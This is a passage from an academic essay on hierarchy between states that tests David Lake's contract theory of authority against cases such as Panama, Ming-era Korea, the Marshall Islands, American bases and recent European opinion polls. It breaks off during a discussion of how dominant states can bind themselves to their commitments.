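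Hurd takes this openness as a sign that the governments thought they could justify their actions. They may also have expected to go unpunished, because American officials had let some earlier violations pass for fear of winning Libya sympathy. The Gambia reportedly sent its plane to thank Libya for paying its overdue contributions to the UN.

Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, asked the UN Security Council's permission before he flew to Libya in July 1998. This is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that states comply out of duty, since several other governments had stopped asking. But Egypt was also receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid, so it may have complied to protect that aid.

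The states' justifications are clearer evidence that legitimacy mattered. Libya never denied the Security Council's authority. It cited the Montreal Convention of 1971, which allows a country to prosecute people suspected of attacking aircraft instead of extraditing them, and took the United States and Britain to the International Court of Justice. Both countries defended themselves there despite the risk of losing, because they had justified the sanctions as a defense of international law.

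Hurd argues that Libya's sincerity doesn't matter, since its arguments gave other governments a respectable reason to defy the sanctions. This is persuasive, but it isn't enough to show that states act out of duty. By his own account, the first governments to defect were mostly undemocratic African ones with little attachment to the norms Libya invoked, and the legal arguments made it politically easier to do what they were already inclined to do. Their motive looks like self-interest. The governments most committed to those norms were slower to defy the sanctions.

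Even the defecting states objected more to this punishment than to the Council's right to punish. In August 1998 the United States and Britain accepted a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Libya had advertised a similar idea in American newspapers in 1994, but American officials had rejected it. The OAU and the Arab League had endorsed the compromise, and the Council suspended the sanctions in April 1999, after Libya handed over the suspects. Hurd concludes that the two powers gave way because they expected to need other states' obedience again, and so cared more about the Council's authority than about a hard line on Libya.

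Others explain the compromise by "sanctions fatigue", the tendency of any sanctions to weaken as governments lose interest and trade becomes more tempting. Hurd replies that without Libya's arguments, defying the sanctions would have hurt a government's reputation more. This is hard to test because there is no otherwise identical case in which Libya didn't make those arguments. The closest comparison is the sanctions on Iraq, which imposed far more hardship and also began to weaken. In 2000, Russian and French planes flew to Baghdad without waiting for the Council's approval, which both governments argued the resolutions had never required.

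## Is the contract between unequal states a fiction?

A state might comply out of fear, self-interest or duty, and any explanation based on these motives assumes that the state already exists and already wants something. Lake's contract assumes this too. His critics reply that hierarchy often created the weaker state or left it unable to refuse. Both seem to be true of Panama, which had the highest security score on his index in 1995.

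In August 1903 Colombia's senate rejected a treaty that would have let the United States build a canal across Panama, which was then part of Colombia. In November Panama broke away, while an American gunboat helped stop Colombian troops from crossing the isthmus. The United States recognized the new country three days later and signed a canal treaty with it twelve days after that. Philippe Bunau-Varilla, a French engineer with a stake in the old French canal company, signed for Panama a few hours before Panama's own delegates reached Washington. The treaty gave the United States the powers of a sovereign, in perpetuity, over a strip ten miles wide, and the United States guaranteed Panama's independence.

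On paper, Panama had exchanged authority for protection, as Lake's theory predicts, but it is hard to say who on the Panamanian side made the exchange.

### Who were the parties?

Constructivists argue that a contract needs parties who exist and have interests before they make it, and that hierarchy helps to create states and their interests. If both claims are true, hierarchy can't have begun with a contract between the states it helped to create.

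Janice Bially Mattern and Ayşe Zarakol (2016), in *Hierarchies in World Politics*, distinguish three ways scholars think hierarchy works. Under a logic of trade-offs, which is Lake's, hierarchy is a bargain that solves a problem for both sides. Under a logic of positionality, a state's place in the hierarchy gives it a role that shapes its behavior. Under a logic of productivity, hierarchy creates the actors, or the political space in which they can act.

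All three apply to Panama. The Americans got a canal, and Panama's leaders got protection from Colombia. Panama's position then affected its politics. Its 1904 constitution let the United States intervene anywhere in the country to restore order, and parties that feared losing an election learned to ask Washington to supervise it. Without American help, there might have been no Panamanian state to sign an agreement.

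In *Theorising Hierarchies*, Zarakol connects this objection with research that treats hierarchy broadly, as inequality that nobody designed. She adds that even Waltz's anarchic world depends on hierarchy, since a state becomes a sovereign actor only by ruling the society inside its borders. Vincent Pouliot, a contributor to the book she introduces, goes further and denies that legitimate authority between states ever exists independently of broader social hierarchies.

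The best reply is that a state created by a hierarchy can still bargain later. In January 1964, more than 20 Panamanians died in riots over the right to fly the Panamanian flag in the Canal Zone. Panama broke off relations with the United States and demanded a new treaty. The treaty it got in 1977 required the United States to hand over the canal by the end of 1999. About two-thirds of Panamanian voters approved it in a plebiscite. By then Panama clearly had interests of its own, whether or not it had in 1903.

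A constructivist could object that Panamanians wanted the canal back because the international system had taught them that a proper country controls its own territory. That is probably true, but society shapes everyone's wants, and if that disqualified them, no contract between two people would count either. The objection is much stronger when the dominant state itself shaped the wants that led a subordinate to accept its authority, as Wendt and Friedheim argued about East Germany, whereas Panamanian nationalism worked against the dominant state.

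So the constructivists refute the idea that hierarchies generally begin with a contract between ready-made states, but not Lake's claim about why hierarchies last. Zarakol argues that contract theorists have paid too little attention to how wider inequalities shape states and their choices, while those who study these inequalities often write as if they explained nearly everything a state does. That approach would make it very hard to understand why Panama got a new treaty.

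### Rank and ritual in East Asia

Subordinates might also defer because they think their lower rank is proper, with protection as a side benefit. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), the political scientist David Kang described an order with China at the top that lasted from the founding of the Ming dynasty in 1368 until the Opium War. Other states ranked according to how far they had adopted Confucian learning and institutions, so Korea ranked above Japan, although Japan was stronger. Lower-ranking rulers sent embassies with tribute and accepted titles from the emperor, and China mostly let them run their own affairs.

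Kang counts only two wars between China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from 1368 to 1841: a Chinese invasion of Vietnam and a Japanese invasion of Korea. He attributes the long peace to shared beliefs about rank, which gave these states less to fight about. China's relations with the nomads on its northern border, who didn't share those beliefs, were far more violent.

The Korean embassies show why exchange may be the wrong model. The first Ming emperor wanted one embassy every three years, but the Korean court pressed to send three every year. A state that sends tribute in exchange for protection doesn't usually ask to send it nine times as often. The Koreans had other reasons for sending embassies. The embassies brought back Chinese books and goods, and a king whom the emperor recognized was safer from rivals at home.

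Zarakol still groups Kang with Lake, since Kang also describes a bargain, though an implicit one. In Kang's account, China's authority was legitimate because China upheld a Confucian order that its subordinates valued. For Lake, subordination has to bring good results, whereas for Kang it also has to seem appropriate. Zarakol reads Edward Keene's work on the European Union similarly. Keene's view is that other countries defer to the EU because it has made itself a model of a good member of international society.

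Historians have two main objections to accounts like Kang's. One is that there was no single system. Peter Perdue, a historian of the Qing dynasty, which followed the Ming, has argued that modern scholars, above all John King Fairbank, assembled the "tribute system" from widely varying practices. Kirk Larsen, a historian of Korea, similarly thinks relations between China and Korea changed too much over the centuries for one model to fit them.

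The other objection is that ritual could hide force or disagreement. The Ming annexed Vietnam in 1407 and held it for about twenty years. The rebels who drove them out soon offered tribute again, most likely to avoid another invasion, and Vietnam's rulers accepted the title of king from China while calling themselves emperors at home. In 1637 the Manchus, who would soon conquer China, invaded Korea, made its king bow to their ruler and took two of the king's sons hostage. Korea then sent them tribute for more than two centuries, although many Korean scholars considered them barbarians and kept dating private documents by the reign of the last Ming emperor. Kang's count omits this invasion because the Manchus did not yet rule China. It also omits the army that the Qing sent into Vietnam in 1788, for reasons that are less clear.

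These objections seriously weaken the idea of a peaceful order based on shared belief. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that the Korean court accepted its rank under the Ming, which good evidence supports. The violence on the northern border is weak evidence either way, because nomads were hard to punish and had a lot to gain from raiding, so they would probably have fought China whatever they believed about rank.

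If Kang is right about Ming Korea, a state can have authority over another without offering it a very good deal. Lake's theory would then explain only one of several sources of authority. The Korean case isn't evidence against the theory in the Americas after 1950, where hardly anyone believed that Washington's rank was part of the natural order.

### Conquest, race and the terms of the deal

A treaty can contain terms that one side never agreed to. In 1889 Ethiopia and Italy signed the Treaty of Wuchale in two languages. The Amharic text allowed Ethiopia's emperor to use Italian diplomats in his dealings with other powers, but the Italian text required him to, which made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate. Emperor Menelik renounced the treaty, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Few other African rulers had an army strong enough to resist terms they had not accepted.

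Postcolonial scholars suspect that talk of a contract between unequal states often resembles the Italian text. They argue that a contract can explain authority only if the people subject to it counted as parties, and for centuries conquest and ideas about race determined who counted. A theory that begins after the conquest and describes the result as an exchange therefore leaves out much of what caused that authority.

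In *The Racial Contract* (1997), the philosopher Charles Mills argued that the modern world was shaped by an agreement among white people, rather than the agreement among free and equal people that thinkers such as Hobbes and Locke described. In his account, white people treated one another as equals and everyone else as less than full persons, whose land and labor they could take. Non-white people were subject to this contract but had no part in making it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, for example, fourteen governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Mills also argued that the people who benefited from the contract learned not to notice it.

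The political theorist Adom Getachew argued in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) that empires harmed colonized peoples partly by excluding them from international society and partly by bringing them in on worse terms than everyone else, which she calls unequal integration. When Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923, it had to make special promises about slavery and the arms trade and agree to report on them. Several European members used forced labor in their own colonies and accepted no such supervision. In 1935 Italy held Ethiopia to those terms, citing slavery there to argue that the country was unfit for membership, and then invaded it.

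In *The Eurocentric Conception of World Politics* (2012), John Hobson argued that most Western theories since the eighteenth century have treated the West as the part of the world that creates order and the rest as the part that receives it. His criticism clearly applies to theories in which a leading state supplies order to willing followers. Lake measured only American hierarchy, and his model gives subordinates little to do except accept, evade or withdraw. Yet Latin American governments did much to establish the norm of non-intervention.

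Lake has several possible answers. His statistics begin in 1950, and he doesn't claim that colonial conquest was a contract. In *Embedded authority*, Paul MacDonald (2017) notes that Lake had written in *Entangling Relations* that voluntarily negotiated hierarchies could be "nearly prohibitive" in cost for dominant states, and had emphasized coercion by technologically superior powers in those cases. According to Zarakol, Lake also accepts in a later chapter that norms of racial inequality to some extent undermined efforts to make non-intervention a firm principle of international law.

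He could also try to fit race into the theory. If British officials trusted white Australians more than they trusted Indians, they would have expected less opportunism from Australia and left it more freedom, and they did leave it more freedom. This would preserve the model's logic but concede much of the postcolonial case, because prejudice would then determine one of the model's main variables.

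The Marshall Islands are the most difficult case for Lake, because conquest, racial inequality and a contract are all part of the same relationship. The United States exploded 67 nuclear bombs there between 1946 and 1958. For most of that time it governed the islands on the United Nations' behalf. In Zarakol's volume this would count as paternalism, a kind of hierarchy that she says no consensual trade-off can explain. Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN in 1954 to stop the tests, but the tests continued. The Compact of 1986 provided $150 million for the damage as a full settlement of all claims. A tribunal set up under the same agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, but it never had the money to pay most of it.

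About 58 percent of Marshallese voters approved that Compact in 1983. Their vote was real consent of a kind, since it shows that a majority preferred the Compact to the alternatives. But the United States had governed the islands for almost forty years and had done much to determine those alternatives. A contract theory measures each side's gain from its position when bargaining began, but it provides no way to examine how that position came about.

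This shows that an arrangement isn't necessarily fair just because both sides gained from it, though the word "contract" makes that easy to assume. Lake's prediction that the Marshallese will comply with American decisions on defense for as long as the arrangement benefits them could still be correct. Where conquest produced the starting point, the theory can explain at most what happened afterwards.

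### The freedom to leave

The anticolonial leaders Getachew studies, among them Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, wanted more than legal independence, because an independent country could still be at the mercy of a stronger one. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this condition domination. In the standard account, Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), a person is unfree if someone else could interfere in her life at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

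Alexander Lanoszka applied this idea to states in *Beyond consent and coercion* (2013). He distinguished hierarchies of domination from hierarchies of non-domination and compared the Soviet and American orders of the Cold War. The distinction shifts the focus from how a state entered a hierarchy to what it can do within it, above all whether it can contest decisions or leave.

The two main alliances had similar written rules for leaving but were very different in practice. The North Atlantic Treaty let members withdraw only after twenty years, and the Warsaw Pact also ran for an initial twenty. On 1 November 1956 Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Soviet tanks attacked Budapest three days later, and the prime minister, Imre Nagy, was hanged in 1958. American troops, by contrast, left France when its government told them to.

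The contrast is less clear outside Europe. In 1954 the CIA organized the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. In 1961 it sent an army of exiles to invade Cuba, and in 1965 American troops landed in the Dominican Republic. Albania, however, left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 without a Soviet invasion, probably because Yugoslavia and Greece lay between it and the nearest Soviet soldiers. Classifying particular relationships is therefore more accurate than classifying whole orders, since the United States allowed France a freedom that it denied to Guatemala.

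The right to leave also affects how much a researcher can learn from a state's decision to stay. Suppose a country would get 5 a year on its own, but would lose c a year to punishment if it left. It will stay as long as the hierarchy is worth at least 5 − c a year to it. Staying therefore shows that the hierarchy is worth at least 5 to it if c is 0, but only at least 1 if c is 4. Lake treats long acquiescence as a sign of consent, but this inference is sound only where the punishment for leaving is small.

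A state that leaves a hierarchy loses the benefits the hierarchy provided, but that loss doesn't make the relationship one of domination. Micronesia would forgo American grants if it ended its Compact, just as a worker who resigns loses her salary. A punishment that the dominant state adds to deter departure is different. The distinction is blurry, though, when a country has organized its whole economy around the benefits and can't realistically replace them.

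Lake and the republicans disagree most clearly about power that nobody uses, such as the long-unused American defense veto over Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. Lake would count the restraint in Washington's favor. A republican would reply that Washington alone decides how long the restraint lasts, so the islands are dominated however well the United States behaves, and only an outside check would change that.

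The best defense of Lake is that domination is a moral category and his theory is about belief. People can accept a ruler who has unchecked power over them, and for most of history most probably did. Pettit's standard is also very hard for states to meet. The United States could do enormous harm to Mexico whenever it wished, and no court could stop it, so by that standard Mexico is dominated whether or not there is any hierarchy between them. Since the concept applies to nearly every weak neighbor of a strong state, we can't use it to identify where authority begins.

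That defense answers the charge that Lake has explained nothing. But where a dominant state punishes those who try to leave, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary, he needs evidence other than quiet obedience that people accept its rule.

### The people in between

MacDonald agrees with Lake that hierarchy means authority, and he thinks scholars who equate hierarchy with inequality miss what is distinctive about it. But he doubts that authority between states works much like authority inside them. Between states, it depends less on written laws and formal procedures than on informal practices and subtle manipulation, and the dominant state usually shares it with local intermediaries. He emphasizes each actor's position in a network of ties, and his main concepts are access, brokerage and yoking.

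The East India Company's rule in India, which figures prominently in his sources, illustrates these ideas. The Company gained access to Indian courts by posting an official called a Resident to each one. Residents could act as brokers because the princes had few direct ties to one another, so messages between them had to pass through the British. In sociology, yoking means joining separate groups so that they work as one. The Company's Bengal Army did something like this when it tied thousands of farming families to British rule through soldiers' pay and pensions.

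If authority runs through such ties, a dominant state can lose it by cutting them, even while its strength is growing. In 1856 the Company annexed Awadh, a kingdom in northern India from which many of its soldiers came. It deposed the king, and its new land settlement took villages from the great landholders. When the Bengal Army mutinied the next year, Awadh became a center of the rebellion, and many of the landholders joined. After the British won, they gave most of the landholders their estates back and promised India's remaining princes that there would be no more annexations.

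Lake could describe this as a broken contract that the British repaired, and his own *Indirect Rule* pays more attention to intermediaries. MacDonald's approach also shows whose contract it was. The British bargained with princes, landholders and soldiers, but not with the peasants who paid the land tax. His emphasis on informal practice suits India better than the Compacts, where a written text defines much of the relationship, but even there somebody on the islands has to receive American officials and decide which of their requests to treat as binding.

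## Who in a subordinate country accepts foreign authority?

The people who receive American officials and carry out their requests often gain more from a hierarchy than their fellow citizens, some of whom lose from it. Lake began his 2020 talk on empire with two such people. Adolfo Díaz, Nicaragua's president for most of the 1910s, asked for American marines to help put down a revolt in 1912, and about a hundred stayed in the capital until 1925. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, took his country into NATO and came first in four elections in a row.

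Both states formally consented to American authority, but Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, wrote in 1915 that the marines were keeping Nicaragua's government in office. Saying that "the state" consented obscures whether its government could win an election on its policy towards Washington or needed Washington's support to survive.

### How indirect rule works

In *Indirect Rule* (2024), Lake argues that the United States has usually ruled through an allied group with similar aims. The United States helps the group against its domestic opponents, and in return the group adopts policies that Washington prefers.

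In the model from his talk, a country's policy is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The dominant state wants 1, the opposition wants 0, and the allied group wants something in between. Without foreign help, the allied group can move policy to

x = λ × π

where π is the effort it puts into influencing policy and λ is its leader's competence. If the dominant state adds support of γ, policy moves to

x = λ × (π + γ)

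Part of γ helps the group hold down the opposition, and the rest pays it to go further than it would like.

Suppose the allied group wants 0.6, its effort is 0.4 and its leader's competence is 1. It gets 0.4 by itself and 0.7 with support of 0.3. With support, the group is 0.1 away from what it wants instead of 0.2, and it has also been paid. The opposition is 0.7 away from what it wants instead of 0.4.

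Whether this arrangement can survive a free election depends on how many voters agree with the allied group. If 60 percent of voters want 0.6 and the rest want 0, a majority prefers 0.7 to 0.4, so the arrangement would survive a vote. If only 20 percent want 0.6, everyone else would vote to end it, so it can last only if they can't vote freely. Lake (2013) adds in *Legitimating Power* that hierarchy is also compatible with democracy when it brings large gains, presumably because protection or trade can make up for a policy that voters dislike.

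The dominant state can also use force. If the assets it has at stake are worth σ, a policy of x is worth σ × x to it. A war that it would win with probability p and at cost c is worth p × σ − c. If σ is 10, p is 0.9 and c is 3, the war is worth 6. The competent ally's policy is worth 7, or 6.7 after subtracting the support, so indirect rule is better than war. If the leader's competence were only 0.5, the same support would move policy to 0.35, which is worth 3.5. The dominant state would then do better to invade, or to find another leader if it could do so at little cost.

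All this gets the dominant state the policies it wants, but it doesn't make people believe in its authority. Goodhart points out that a dominant state can't manipulate legitimacy itself, and an opposition that has lost this much has little reason to think its loss was rightful.

### Three regions

Lake compared three regions on these variables, though he called his judgments about the Middle East tentative:

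| | Caribbean basin, 1898–1932 | Europe, 1945–1955 | Middle East, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the allied group's aims were to Washington's | Moderately | Very | Not very |
| Competence of leaders | Low to moderate | High | Moderate |
| Cost of supporting the allied group | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost of replacing a leader | Low | High | Moderate |
| Cost of war to the United States | Low | High | Moderate |

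In the Caribbean basin, the United States could replace leaders easily, so the model predicts that it would do so often. It had helped drive out two Nicaraguan presidents in the two years before Díaz took office. Lake argues that the benefits of hierarchy there went to a governing elite and that the hierarchy required autocracy, because the gains were small and typical citizens and the US government wanted quite different things.

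In western Europe, the gains were larger and citizens' aims were closer to American ones, but there was still opposition. In 1949 Kurt Schumacher, who led West Germany's Social Democrats, called Adenauer the chancellor of the Allies, and his party fought rearmament and NATO membership for most of the next decade. It lost the elections of 1953 and 1957 and accepted NATO in 1960. When a Social Democrat became chancellor in 1969, West Germany stayed in the alliance. This record is better evidence of public consent than any agreement Adenauer signed, because voters could have chosen his opponents. But the United States sometimes supported friendly groups secretly, as when the CIA paid Italy's Christian Democrats before the 1948 election.

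Lake argues that in the Middle East, the gains from hierarchy again look small and citizens' preferences are far from those of the United States, so Washington has backed sympathetic authoritarian rulers. Bahrain seems to fit this pattern. A Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population, and the country hosts the headquarters of the American Fifth Fleet. In 2011 the monarchy crushed mass protests with help from Saudi troops, and the fleet stayed. But the same family had ruled Bahrain since the eighteenth century, long before the Americans arrived, so hierarchy may have helped autocracy survive but didn't create it.

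The comparison explains a good deal, but it would be hard to prove wrong. For the Middle East, Lake's model predicts indirect rule, but allows for coercion or no foreign rule if supporting the allied group is burdensome enough. Benjamin Fordham, a political scientist who reviewed the book, finds the mechanism persuasive. It explains, for example, why anti-American feeling is so strong in countries officially allied with the United States. He also thinks the case studies show that processes other than indirect rule are at work, and that they don't explain why resistance takes such different forms.

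Hierarchy also creates winners and losers within the dominant state. In *International Legitimacy Lost*, Lake (2018) argued that a populist and nationalist coalition in the United States was challenging the internationalists who had prevailed there since the Second World War.

### Bases after a change of regime

If a hierarchy depends on one group, it should be in trouble when that group loses power. Alexander Cooley's *Base Politics* (2008) examines this in countries that hosted American bases and became more democratic. A dictator can sign a base agreement for his own benefit, and the agreement is safe while he stays in power. When he falls, new politicians can win votes by attacking it as the old regime's deal. Once democratic institutions have settled and an elected parliament has approved new terms, the bases usually become much less controversial.

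Spain followed this pattern. In 1953 its dictator, Francisco Franco, let the United States build bases there, and a secret note allowed American forces to use them against evident communist aggression after doing little more than notifying Madrid. After Franco died in 1975, the bases came to symbolize American support for him. In 1986 Spaniards voted in a referendum to stay in NATO, on terms that included fewer American troops in Spain. Two years later the United States agreed to remove 72 fighter aircraft from a base outside Madrid.

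In Kyrgyzstan, the American air base at Manas bought fuel from companies linked to the family of President Askar Akayev. After a revolution overthrew him in 2005, his successor demanded $200 million a year in rent instead of about $2 million, and settled for $17.4 million. In the Philippines, the Senate voted against the American bases in 1991, five years after the dictator Ferdinand Marcos fell. The Philippines' growing leverage over sunk American investments can explain why the price of the bases rose under Marcos, but regime change better explains why the Senate rejected them altogether.

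Settled democracies can still divide the burdens of a base very unequally. Okinawa has less than 1 percent of Japan's land but about 70 percent of the land in Japan used exclusively by American forces. In a 2019 prefectural referendum, 72 percent of voters opposed the landfill for a new marine air base, but the national government continued the work. People in Tokyo get the same protection as Okinawans without the noise or the crime. Under Lake's theory, if a national majority accepts American authority, that acceptance can bind the Okinawans too, but it would be odd to say they had consented.

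### Opinion in host countries

Public opinion in host countries is important in Lake's theory, but until recently there was little systematic evidence about how contact with American troops affects it. *Outside the Wire* (Allen, Flynn and colleagues 2020) reports an online survey of about 1,000 people in each of 14 host countries, including Germany, Japan, Turkey and Kuwait, conducted between September and November 2018. Respondents were asked for their opinions of the American troops in their country, the American government and the American people. They were also asked whether they, or their friends and relatives, had met American troops or earned money from their presence.

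Researchers expected contact to weaken stereotypes. An official at an American base in Germany told them that she shows visiting local councillors the recycling facilities because Germans think Americans don't sort their trash.

People who had met American troops were more likely than otherwise similar people to have a positive opinion of them instead of a neutral one. They were also more likely to have a negative opinion instead of a neutral one. The coefficients are 0.578 and 0.255, which means that contact multiplied the odds of a positive answer over a neutral one by e^0.578, or 1.78, and the odds of a negative answer over a neutral one by 1.29. Suppose 40 percent of people without contact are positive, 40 percent neutral and 20 percent negative. The corresponding shares for people with contact are in the ratio

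(40 × 1.78) : 40 : (20 × 1.29)

or about 52, 29 and 19 percent. So although contact goes with stronger opinions in both directions, nearly all the movement in this example is from neutral to positive.

Money from the bases had a less obvious effect. People whose friends or relatives earned some were more positive about the troops and about 13 percent less likely to be negative. Those who earned some themselves were less often negative but no more often positive.

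Contact can't explain all of this, because people who dislike Americans may avoid meeting them. Allen and colleagues partly address this problem by asking about friends and relatives, whose contacts a respondent can't easily control. People whose friends or relatives had met the troops also viewed them more positively, but the difference was smaller.

Personal contact had no clear connection with opinions of the American government. In nearly half of the countries, people with no contact or benefit most often had a "very unfavorable" view of that government, but were mostly neutral or mildly favorable towards the troops. Turkey was the only country where they were also very unfavorable towards the troops.

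The survey excluded countries where American forces were fighting. Allen and colleagues treat the American presence in Germany, Italy and Japan as consensual, although it began with an invasion, because those countries' governments have repeatedly signed agreements to continue it. The agreements are evidence of the governments' consent, but Lake's later work gives us reason not to assume that the public agrees. Allen and colleagues put more weight on the public in their later book, *Beyond the Wire*. According to New Books Network's summary, they argue that American deployments now last only with the support of host populations, who can also consider what other major powers offer.

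### Ally, threat or necessary partner

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, regularly asks Europeans how they see the United States. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports the answers of 19,481 people in 15 countries in May 2026. Only 11 percent called the United States an ally, down from 22 percent in November 2024. Half called it a "necessary partner", and 25 percent called it a rival or an adversary. "Necessary partner" was already ahead of "ally" in an earlier poll, which *Europeans think US is 'necessary partner' not 'ally', study finds* (Corlin and Lory, 2025) reported less than a month after Donald Trump returned to office.

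Law and Justice in Poland and Reform UK in Britain were the only parties whose supporters still saw the United States mainly as an ally. These supporters seem to belong to an allied group in Lake's sense. Neither party was in government, yet both countries continued to host American forces, so American hierarchy in Europe evidently doesn't depend on the most pro-American parties being in power.

Majorities in every country thought the United States would not support them if they were attacked. Yet only 29 percent favored replacing NATO with a purely European organization, while 28 percent opposed it and most of the others had no firm view. Lake's theory, in which subordinates accept authority in return for protection, might lead us to expect more people to want to leave. Support for leaving may have been low partly because most people expected relations to improve after Trump. They also trusted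 at least some of their European neighbors to help, and most of those neighbors are in NATO too.

Support for independence depends on the wording of the question. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europeans call for greater independence* found that the share of EU citizens who thought the Union should "go its own way" after its long partnership with Washington rose from 63 percent in 2024 to 73 percent by March 2026. Respondents could agree with that phrase without supporting withdrawal from any existing arrangement. Asking people to choose between "ally" and "rival" can also mislead, because some would choose both. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, Canadians named the United States more often than any other country both as their most important ally and as their greatest threat.

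### Four different attitudes

Liking a country, trusting its leader, wanting its protection and accepting its right to command are four different attitudes. Most polls measure the first two, and some come close to the third. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026. These are their results, in percentages of adults, for five members of NATO:

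| | Have a favorable view of the United States | Have confidence in Trump on world affairs | Call the United States a reliable partner | Say it considers the interests of countries like theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 58 | 44 | 65 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 41 | 26 | 49 | 26 |
| Germany | 27 | 16 | 39 | 23 |
| France | 27 | 15 | 27 | 10 |
| Sweden | 19 | 11 | 31 | 8 |

Having a favorable view of the United States, having confidence in its president and considering it a reliable partner are related but clearly different attitudes. In Germany, 39 percent call the United States a reliable partner and only 27 percent have a favorable view of it, so at least 12 percent consider it reliable without viewing it favorably. In the Philippines, 68 percent have confidence in Trump, but only 56 percent have a favorable view of the United States. Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term,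 international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* nevertheless reports a growing correlation between favorable views of the country and confidence in its president in a comparison of 23 countries.

National averages can also hide the conflict that Lake describes. In Israel, 96 percent of Jews but only 19 percent of Arabs have a favorable view of the United States. In Nigeria, the figures are 82 percent for Christians and 36 percent for Muslims. The gap in Israel fits the idea that groups with less power resent the dominant state more, but the gap in Nigeria does not. Nigeria's president is a Muslim, and 73 percent of Nigerian Muslims had a favorable view only a year earlier. A group's place in domestic politics rarely changes that fast, so American policy or the news about it is a more likely cause of the drop.

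Popularity is an especially poor guide to authority. WRVO (2026) reported that, in the same set of surveys, people in 25 of the 36 places, including Canada, viewed China more favorably than the United States. Yet an American general commands the joint organization that defends Canada's airspace, and no Chinese officer has a comparable role there. Public opinion could eventually change that arrangement, but Canadians' more favorable view of China has not given it any authority over Canada.

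Few surveys ask about the right to command. Allen and colleagues came fairly close by asking how much influence the United States had in the respondent's country and whether that influence was good or bad. But a Pole can think American influence is good for Poland and still believe that the Polish parliament should make every final decision.

A better question would describe a command that the respondent might dislike. Researchers could ask Palauans whether their government should turn away a Chinese naval ship if Washington told it to, even if Palau's leaders saw no danger in the visit. They could tell a random half of the respondents that the Compact gives the United States this right. If 40 percent of the uninformed half and 60 percent of the informed half said Palau should obey, the difference would suggest that the right itself influenced some answers. Some people might still be thinking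 of the Compact money, so a follow-up would have to ask whether Palau should obey if refusing carried no penalty.

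## How does a dominant state lose its authority?

Surveys rarely show whether people accept a foreign state's right to command, but the loss of that acceptance can be easier to see. In 478 BC many Greek cities put Athens in charge of an alliance against Persia and agreed to supply ships or money every year. The Athenian navy kept the Persians away, but it also besieged the island of Naxos when it tried to leave the alliance, and forced it to stay. By 454 BC the Athenians had moved the common treasury to Athens. According to Plutarch, Pericles' opponents complained that he was spending the allies' money on temples. After Athens lost a huge fleet in Sicily in 413 BC, several of its most important allies rebelled.

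Realists can cite the timing of the revolt, since the allies waited until Athens was weak. But the allies had originally wanted Athens to lead them, so their grievances also support Lake's explanation. The two explanations are compatible, because subordinates may stop believing in a ruler's right to command long before they can safely revolt.

### The commitment problem

A state strong enough to keep order can also exploit the countries it protects, and nobody can make it keep a promise not to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

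In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what the winners of major wars have done with their new power. A winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or build an order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to calm their fears that it will dominate or abandon them.

A leading state practices what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint when it joins institutions that limit how it may use its power. In return, weaker states commit themselves to an order that favors the leader and may outlast its lead. Such institutions "limit the returns to power", so a state that loses a dispute knows it hasn't lost everything, much like a party that loses an election. Ikenberry finds increasingly ambitious attempts at this in 1815, 1919 and 1945. He thinks the 1945 attempt explains why NATO outlived the Soviet threat. He also thinks it helped Soviet leaders accept a united Germany inside NATO,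 since they had less reason to expect Western states to take advantage of them.

Ikenberry argues that wide gaps in power make this bargain more attractive, because the leader has more to offer and weak states have more to fear. But the wider the gap, the less an institution can do if the leader ignores it. He answers that institutions hold better between democracies. Yet agreements between democracies can still fail, as one did after the settlement of 1919. France gave up its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany in return for British and American promises to defend it. The US Senate never approved the American promise, so the British one, which depended on it, lapsed.

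### Which devices bind?

A device binds a dominant state if it makes exploiting others much harder or leaves the state much worse off for doing so. It is only a signal if the state could still exploit others but has shown, by accepting the device, that it is less likely to.

Multilateral bodies mostly help a dominant state signal its intentions and do little to constrain it. The United States has a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block its most important decisions. Robert Kagan observed in *Multilateralism, American Style* (The Washington Post, 2002) that even Americans who wanted the Council's approval for a war in Iraq thought their country could invade if the Council refused.

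Consultation can mean only that a dominant state tells an ally what it has already decided. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy sent Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to tell Charles de Gaulle about the planned blockade. De Gaulle asked whether Acheson had come to consult him or to inform him, and Acheson admitted he had come to inform him.

Limits on a dominant state's use of force work best when they change what forces it has in the other country. After the last American troops left the Philippines in 1992, the United States would have had to send forces back before it could use them there. It could have broken a written promise to keep troops in their barracks much more easily.

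Domestic politics can constrain a dominant state more tightly, because a government usually obeys its own courts and legislature. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Donald Trump's tariffs did not authorize them. But Congress can't make a president fight for an ally, and Trump announced a new worldwide tariff under a different law on the day of the ruling. The plaintiffs in the tariff case were American businesses and states, and allies had no comparable right to a hearing.

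Signals still matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose allies think there is a 60 percent chance that the leading state's government is restrained. A restrained government would work through a joint council 90 percent of the time, and an exploitative one 30 percent of the time. If the government works through the council, the allies' confidence should rise to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.82

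If it ignores the council, their confidence should fall to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18

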